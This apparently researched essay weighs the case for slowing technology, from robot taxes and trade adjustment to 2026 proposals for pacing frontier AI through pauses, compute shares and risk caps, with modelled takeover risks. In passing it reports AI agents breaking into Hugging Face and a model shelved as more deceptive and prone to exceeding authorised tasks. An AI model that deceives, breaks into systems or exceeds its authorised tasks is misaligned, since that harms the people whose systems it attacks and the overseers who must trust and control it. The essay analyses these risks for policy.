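In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who had lost their jobs at struggling companies still earned about 25 percent less years later than they otherwise would have. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost an average of 1.4 years' worth of earnings over the rest of their careers, compared with 2.8 years' worth when unemployment was above 8 percent. This suggests that spreading layoffs out would reduce the harm, although a recession differs from automation in other ways.

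Chinese imports to the United States tripled within a few years. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that workers in the affected industries lost an average of half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007, compared with workers elsewhere. The losses were concentrated in the towns that made the competing goods. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, cites research finding that the losses also harmed working-class men's health and chances of starting a family.

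Regional losses from trade can keep growing for decades. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, in *Labor Market Responses to Tariffs*, review evidence that the effects of trade develop slowly. Their earlier study of Brazil found that tariff cuts affected regional earnings three times as much after 20 years as after 10. A delay of a year or two would do little to reduce losses that develop this slowly. These studies also measure the harm from the whole change and cannot show how much of it came from speed, because nobody has observed the same imports arriving more gradually.

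### Taxing automation for a while

Several economists have modelled how much a government should slow automation that it expects to go ahead anyway. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) assume that people choose routine or non-routine work before starting their careers and cannot change later. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so the gap in hourly pay grows. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the pay gap, which makes cutting hours less tempting.

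In the paper's 2020 revision, the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the first decade, 2.2 percent in the second and 0.6 percent in the third. It then falls to zero, because everyone who chose an occupation before the policy began has retired by then. The overall gain is equivalent to 0.21 percent more consumption. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2 percent, and non-routine workers who are already employed lose about as much.

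If robot prices fell as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015, the best tax on robots would be 5.7 percent in the first decade and 0.2 percent in the second. In this model, the best slowdown is therefore shorter when automation is faster, partly because holding back very cheap robots wastes more output. The government would also have to keep its promise to end the tax, even though some younger people would by then be stuck in routine work too and it would be tempted to continue the tax for their sake.

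Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation even if the government does not care about inequality. Displaced workers earn less until they find a new occupation, and they cannot borrow enough to cover the gap. Suppose a worker can spend $20,000 this year and expects to spend $40,000 in five years. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, this worker would give up $2 in five years for $1 now. A company using a 4 percent interest rate would give up only $1.22. The company therefore automates sooner than it would if it valued early income as highly as the worker does.

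Beraja and Zorzi match their model to American wages since 1980. Automation gets halfway in 16 years without a tax on it, and in 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain 0.80 percent, other workers lose 0.19 percent, and society as a whole gains 0.20 percent. The model's reason for a tax is that displaced workers face limits on borrowing, and it would disappear if they could borrow freely.

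*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) shows that a government can calculate the best tax on robots from their measured effect on wages at different income levels, without most assumptions about how robots replace workers. Its key assumption is that the government must use the same income tax schedule for every kind of worker. If the government could tax each kind separately, it would have no reason to tax robots.

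Their April 2022 draft put the best robot tax between 3.8 and 6.4 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports 1 to 3.7 percent for the published version, and about 0.1 percent or less for a tax on imports. The best robot tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then increases inequality less. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

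| Model | Why slow automation? | Best tax | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older workers cannot change occupation | 5.1 percent in the first decade | After 30 years |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow enough | 5 to 7 percent in the first decade | After about 25 years |
| Costinot and Werning | Income tax cannot differ by kind of worker | 1 to 3.7 percent | No fixed end |
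| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers take decades to move | 7.5 to 10 percent in the first decade | Phased out gradually |

These arguments support slowing the use of a technology, not its invention. Suppose companies want to install 100 machines, 10 of which would save less than $5,000 each. A tax of $5,000 per machine stops those 10, which loses less than $50,000 in savings. It also raises $450,000 from the other 90, which the government can give to displaced workers. If slower research instead made each machine cost $5,000 more, companies would also forgo those 10, but the $450,000 would be spent on the higher cost of the other 90 and couldn't go to workers. Lehr and Restrepo estimate no overall gain from slower progress in automation, even without a tax. A moratorium on use also raises no money, and it stops the most valuable machines along with the least valuable.

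How gradual a change should be depends on how quickly workers can move to other industries. Colombia cut its tariffs by 37.5 percent over two years, starting in 1990. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place in 2000, because only about 3 percent of workers left the affected industries each year. The rapid cut would have been right if about 20 percent had left each year.

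### Could income support do the same?

A government could pay displaced workers directly instead of slowing automation. Lehr and Restrepo agree that this would be better if the government could pay exactly the people who lost out, and that the best tax on the technology would then be zero.

It is hard to tell which workers lost their jobs to a machine or an import. The American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme tries to identify those who lost them to trade. According to an estimate that Lehr and Restrepo cite, its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar that workers lost to Chinese competition. Support for everyone on a low income avoids the problem but weakens the incentive to work. Lehr and Restrepo find that the best response therefore combines more generous support with a temporary tax on the technology.

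Support on this scale would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching what their tax does for displaced workers would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run cost of the trade programme at its 2022 budget. But most of this money would move from some people to others, whereas slower automation reduces output. The high cost is therefore better evidence that governments would be unwilling to pay for the support than that the support would be wasteful.

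The case for income support gets stronger if AI displaces most workers at once. The government would not need to work out who had lost out. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the best robot tax is zero once robots do all the routine work. Neither their model nor Beraja and Zorzi's includes foreign companies. If only one country taxed automation, its companies could lose business to foreign rivals that automated, and its workers could lose their jobs anyway.

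### AI and jobs so far

The evidence on AI is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The falls were mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

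*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer contracts are ending too, and companies that use AI heavily do not employ significantly fewer people overall than other companies.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

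These findings can all be true. Young people who would have become programmers may be taking other jobs, which lowers employment in one occupation without raising unemployment. If so, they are adjusting as Adão and colleagues would expect, but the early losses are falling on new workers, whereas the robot tax in Rebelo and colleagues' model is meant to protect older ones. Young people can usually change direction more easily, but someone who has just finished a computing degree has already paid for training that may no longer be a good choice.

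The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. If so, a tax to slow adoption would add little. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025. The survey suggests that companies could reorganise around AI faster than they did around electric motors or early computers. It does not refute the prediction, because using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one.

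### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Schools, courts and electoral authorities also need time to adjust, and laws often change more slowly than technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The paper traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act at the first two stages, and adaptation acts at the other three.

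| Threat | Avoid the dangerous use | Defend against the initial harm | Remedy the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made election propaganda | Make election interference a crime | Label or detect AI-made content | Investigate, and rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Agree internationally to prosecute attackers | Share warnings and use AI in defence | Keep backup systems and repair damage quickly |

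Measures at different stages reinforce each other. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts at fraud, 10 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The total loss is $5 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per victim would reduce the total to an eighth of that, or $625,000. (These figures are invented too.)

Like Helen Toner, Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become less practical as AI gets cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, hinders medical researchers as well as terrorists. Delay and adaptation therefore work best together, as in adaptation buffers.

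Little is known about how much protection a year of adaptation provides. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and do not claim that each one works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well such measures work for AI. It recommends trying them on a small scale and measuring the results after deployment.

### Can people adapt to something they have not met?

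If people learn mainly from experience, delaying a technology may leave them no better prepared for it. *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that forecasters often imagine a new threat striking a society that does not respond. It gives the example of Covid-19, when the response was late and clumsy but most people changed how they lived. They did so after the disease appeared, though experts had warned of a pandemic for years.

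This is an argument for releasing a technology gradually. Suppose developers will have four increasingly powerful versions of an AI system ready a year apart.

| Policy | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release each when ready | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| Withhold everything until year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Release one every two years | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 |

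Suppose a developer could release four increasingly powerful versions of a technology, one a year from year 1. If it withholds them all until year 4, the most powerful version arrives no later than it would have, and people have no experience with the earlier ones. If it releases one every two years instead, the most powerful version arrives three years later, and people have twice as long to get used to each step. The objection to withholding therefore doesn't apply to a delay in which the early versions still come out. But the developer can keep to the slower schedule only if its rivals don't release equivalent systems first.

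OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to produce disinformation. It published the smallest of four versions in February. By August, two graduate students had built and published their own copy of the largest version. OpenAI released the original in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave researchers some months to study the smaller versions, but GPT-2 did so little harm that the episode is a weak test of whether gradual release works.

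Early release can also cause the entrenchment Collingridge described, because people may adapt to a system by relying on it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that companies that deploy AI agents, which act on people's behalf, shape habits that others then have to live with. A limited release, like the trials in Gans's model, reduces this problem.

People can sometimes prepare for a threat they have never faced. For example, they can prepare for quantum attacks on encryption because mathematicians can describe those attacks exactly. Experts often disagree about what harm AI will cause, so experience with weaker systems is more valuable there. But that experience is useful only if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones and people can recover from the failures. People could not prepare for mirror bacteria this way, because they might not recover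 from even a small release.

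## What could a slowdown of frontier AI buy?

The best-known attempt to slow AI development failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped and no government forced one to.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that models then were too weak to deceive people significantly or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and now wants to slow frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time.

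### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not ask for a slowdown.

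Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had shown how badly a group of AI systems could behave. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He believes spending an extra year or two making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

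He still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants a law with speed limits, such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Some members of the US Congress have drafted laws that could slow AI development. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

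The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international agreement that would put off superintelligence until about 2040. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out measures that the United States could adopt alone.

### Four ways to slow the leading companies

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
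|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could prepare training data and better methods for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Companies may avoid the most relevant safety research to protect their secrets |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
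| Risk cap | Each company may create at most a 1 percent existential risk a month | Assessors must estimate the risk well and resist pressure from companies |

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then adopting the second or third option, and eventually the risk cap. The second option includes a publication rule because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. If a company has to publish the results, using that computing power to improve its models would help its competitors as much as itself.

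A cap of 1 percent a month is extremely loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The group chose 1 percent because it doubts that the United States could do much better without falling behind China.

It illustrates the choice with four judgments:

- At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering, which the group calls the Automated Coder, to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work.
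- That transition would carry a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take control from humans.
- Risk caps could reduce the chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.
- China is four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the Act only once AI could automate software engineering, the transition might be over before the measures applied.

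A monthly cap on risk limits the total risk only if the number of months is also limited. If each of three companies creates a hazard of 0.01 a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.54 and the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent. Over 30 months, the chance rises to 59 percent.

### What is a month's pause worth?

Gan used these judgments to calculate when a pause reduces the total risk. A month's pause gives researchers time to learn things that make all later models safer, but people spend that month exposed to the current model. The value of the month is therefore

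knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level, 5 percent of a company's computing power, removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. That counts as 0.086 of knowledge, because e^(−0.086) is 0.917. The hazard still ahead at the start is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The first AI model in the period is fairly safe, so standing still adds only about 0.002 a month. The first month's pause is therefore worth

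0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

It reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Later months are worth less, as Gan's formulas show.

| When the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Hazard a month's research removes | Hazard of standing still for a month | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
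| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of delay turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. Capability also rises very quickly near the end of the scenario, so three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

The value of the pause also depends on how the company uses its computing power during it. If the company moves its capability researchers' share to safety research, it learns about twice as fast as usual, and the first month is worth 0.255. If it uses all of its computing power to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's first option, it learns half as fast as usual, and the first month is worth about 0.057.

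A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual level, adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 units of knowledge. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause year itself adds 0.018 of hazard. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

This calculation shows how productive safety research would need to be for the AI Futures Project's estimate to hold. It does not confirm the estimate, because Gan chose the figure of 8.3 percent to produce that result. The group's 40 percent was also for risk caps, and Gan assumed that a year's pause would work equally well. If safety research were half as productive, the same pause would leave a 57 percent risk. If it achieved nothing, the risk would rise slightly, to 76 percent.

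Other people put the risk at full speed much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. The next table assumes that a year's pause removes the same proportion of the hazard in each case.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Reduction |
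|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 40 percent | 35 points |
| 25 percent | 10 percent | 15 points |
| 10 percent | 4 percent | 6 points |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 3 points |

Cutting the risk from AI by even three percentage points could justify a year's delay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, weighs delay much as Bostrom does, but thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high and uses 0.75 percent. He also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of other existential catastrophes. On these figures, another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. That is plausible for the first year, when the easiest safety work remains to be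 done.

### Promising both safety and speed

A government might promise to keep the risk AI creates each month within a fixed limit, and to give up no more than a year of the country's lead by slowing down. Gan shows that it can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

Gan sets the cap at a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies combined. Without any safety knowledge, just running the last and most capable model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. Researchers would have to halve that hazard almost six times to meet the cap. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so the work would take at least 17 months. The 12-month delay extends development from 18 months to at most 30. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes,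 the company could not meet the cap even by using all its computing power for safety research for the full 30 months.

The company also has to build the more capable models. Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following the original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the development work takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and nearly all the rest can go to safety research. Customers get no service for 30 months under this plan, but the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent.

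A cap on monthly risk can backfire if the government sets it without knowing how productive safety research is. In Gan's simulations, a company that slows down enough to obey the cap uses 25 months of lead if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the second case, the total risk is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed, because the company spends so much longer with dangerous models. Minimum shares of computing power fix the delay in advance, though the risk remains uncertain. In the same case, they would still use only a year of lead and would reduce the total risk by 15 points.

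### Early or late?

In Gan's basic scenario, a company that stops capability research for the first 12 months and moves the computing power to safety research cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and starting the pause later does no better. The AI Futures Project instead wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. Bostrom's model with a short pause near the end also relies on a burst of progress in safety research.

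The two positions are closer than they sound. Gan's early pause begins when AI can automate software engineering, and the AI Futures Project is confident that slowing aggressively would be good from about that point. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to slow aggressively before then.

Gan also tested two conditions that might make a later pause better. Safety research could become more productive as models improve, or lessons from early models could stop applying to later ones.

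| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start for a 12-month pause | Risk if the pause starts immediately | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Three times higher | All | Month 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Three times higher | Half | Month 9 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

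Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both conditions hold, and then it lowers the risk by just three points. It might help more if productivity rose more than threefold. But a government that plans to act late could easily miss its chance. The AI Futures Project warns that the government might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the critical level until AI had already passed more dangerous levels.

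In Gan's model, the company keeps running its best AI throughout the pause, which makes late pauses look worse than they need to. At month 17, a month's research still removes 0.057 of hazard, so the pause would be worthwhile if the company could reduce the hazard of standing still from 0.183 to below 0.057. It might do so by allowing only safety researchers to use the AI, under tight controls. Risk caps would encourage companies to do this.

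*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues for slowing down late when the leading company has only a short lead. It recommends accepting some earlier risk of losing control to save time for the stage when people hand safety work over to AI systems. But it acknowledges that if methods for controlling AI do not keep up, continuing to that stage probably carries a substantial risk of AI takeover. An earlier pause would then be better.

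### How much time would rivals allow?

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover under plans with different amounts of time for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation and gains about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D has only a small team with limited computing power inside a company, and Plan E has even less support. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

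The extra time accounts for only part of this large difference. A world that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend more on safety, enforce its rules better and have more careful people in charge. If an economic crisis caused the same slowdown by stopping investment in chips, the risk might fall much less.

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down and then speed up again if China was about to overtake it, and that China might slow down too. The group also thinks American companies are far from able to keep out government hackers. If they race ahead, China could steal their best models almost as soon as they build them, so slowing down while improving security might lengthen the American lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier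 Essay*, agrees that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions, and adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as export controls on chips.

These replies support a slowdown of about a year, and the AI Futures Project accepts that the United States, acting alone, could gain little more than that. A longer slowdown needs an agreement between countries. Carlsmith argues that this may be easier to reach than people assume, because each country may want to hold back if the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

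Suppose the country values survival at 100 if it leads the world afterwards, 40 if its rival does and 70 if they share power. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. (These additions to Carlsmith's example are invented.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country should rush if its rival does, but hold back if its rival holds back. An agreement would then need each side to trust the other to hold back, but neither would gain by breaking it. But if the country valued sharing power at 50 instead of 70, holding back together would be worth 45, and it would rush whatever its rival did. Carlsmith also points out that leaders who don't believe in the danger would see no reason to hold back.

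Secret research could end a slowdown sooner than its participants intended. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on AI, with less computing power for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of a pause lasting a few years, but he has serious doubts about one lasting decades.

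### Who would control the brakes?

Carlsmith worries most that slowing AI could put too much power in a few hands. He worries less about national regulation, because a regulator could approve AI models without controlling any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. But no neutral body has that authority over rival countries, so an international slowdown might lead to a single shared AI project, or to one country using military superiority to enforce the rules. Searching the world for secret research could also require frightening levels of surveillance.

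Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. Those measures would help, but an expiry date is a weakness if a rival plans to wait out the slowdown. He adds that unrestricted development could concentrate power too, since the first company or government to build superintelligence might dominate the others.

Some ways of slowing down would spread power more widely. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), doesn't want to slow AI down, but he suggests that people who do should propose barring the company with the best model from using it for frontier AI research, while letting everyone else do so. He thinks that letting only the leader use its best model for research makes the imbalance of power worse. Similarly, under the AI Futures Project's third option, companies would probably release each model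 to the public before they could use it to build the next one.

Risk caps depend on assessors' judgment, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing power are harder to abuse this way because the same percentages apply to every company.

### When would development resume?

A slowdown needs a stated test that must be met before it ends. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt that would last until researchers had "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". This goal does not specify what evidence a regulator should accept, so supporters of a halt could agree on it and still disagree for years about whether anyone had met it.

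Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days has a clear end, but it may end before researchers have solved a problem. If companies did no other capability work during each wait, four waits would use up 8 to 12 months, which is most or all of the lead that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can give up.

Carlsmith prefers a test at each new level of capability. A company would explain why its next model would be safe, and a third party would decide whether the company could proceed. The standard could change with circumstances, such as if a secret project was catching up. He warns against demanding a formal proof or near-universal agreement, because other dangers continue while people wait. Like Carlsmith's test, Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits change as evidence arrives.

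This kind of approval is harder to organise between rival countries. An international body would need to know how an American model worked to judge whether it was safe, and American officials would expect any Chinese staff to pass that knowledge on. Secret projects could then use it to catch up faster. Carlsmith sees no complete solution, although AI might be able to check a safety case without revealing its details. A simple halt would avoid the problem, but only until countries wanted to resume.

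### Would anyone use the time well?

When Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of computing power raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because companies spend longer with each dangerous model. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research raises it by 17 points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and companies later move through the most dangerous levels faster.

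That last result reverses the usual overhang objection, but only because Gan assumes that moving twice as fast doesn't make each step more dangerous. If people need time to notice problems, a sudden jump after the pause could easily be worse than steady progress. The AI Futures Project takes this risk seriously for international agreements, because they could leave large amounts of computing power unused. Its 2040 plan would let countries destroy one another's AI computing power if the agreement collapsed.

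People who want a slowdown also disagree about what to do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a halt, doubt that humans today are intelligent enough to make superintelligence safe, and would use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most ways of enhancing it to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a pause is likely to last. He would rather use AI systems to do safety research, because human researchers are few and slow. A slowdown meant for that must leave safety research enough computing power and access to capable models.

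Some evidence suggests that companies will delay a model for safety reasons. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

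The decision shows that a failed test can stop a release even when competition is intense. It is much weaker evidence about a slowdown in development. Customers waited only about a month longer for a new flagship model, and OpenAI evidently kept working on its successor. It is also unclear from the reports how much of that time or computing power went into fixing the problems, or whether the fixes would work on more capable models.

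Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say about slowing down. Anthropic has suggested a global agreement to slow or pause AI, with a credible way to check that the leading laboratories comply. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". Mowshowitz considers Anthropic more sincere than Giansiracusa does, but objects that it is still racing towards superintelligence with inadequate safeguards.

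Outside evaluators could settle part of this dispute. Anthropic has begun working with some who have employee-like access, and they could check how much computing power goes to safety research. Gan's results depend on whether that research makes later models safer, which would be harder for evaluators to judge. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a trial in which each company uses about 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and publishes the results. That share is small enough to do little harm if companies misuse it, and other researchers could test whether the published methods still work on the next generation of models.
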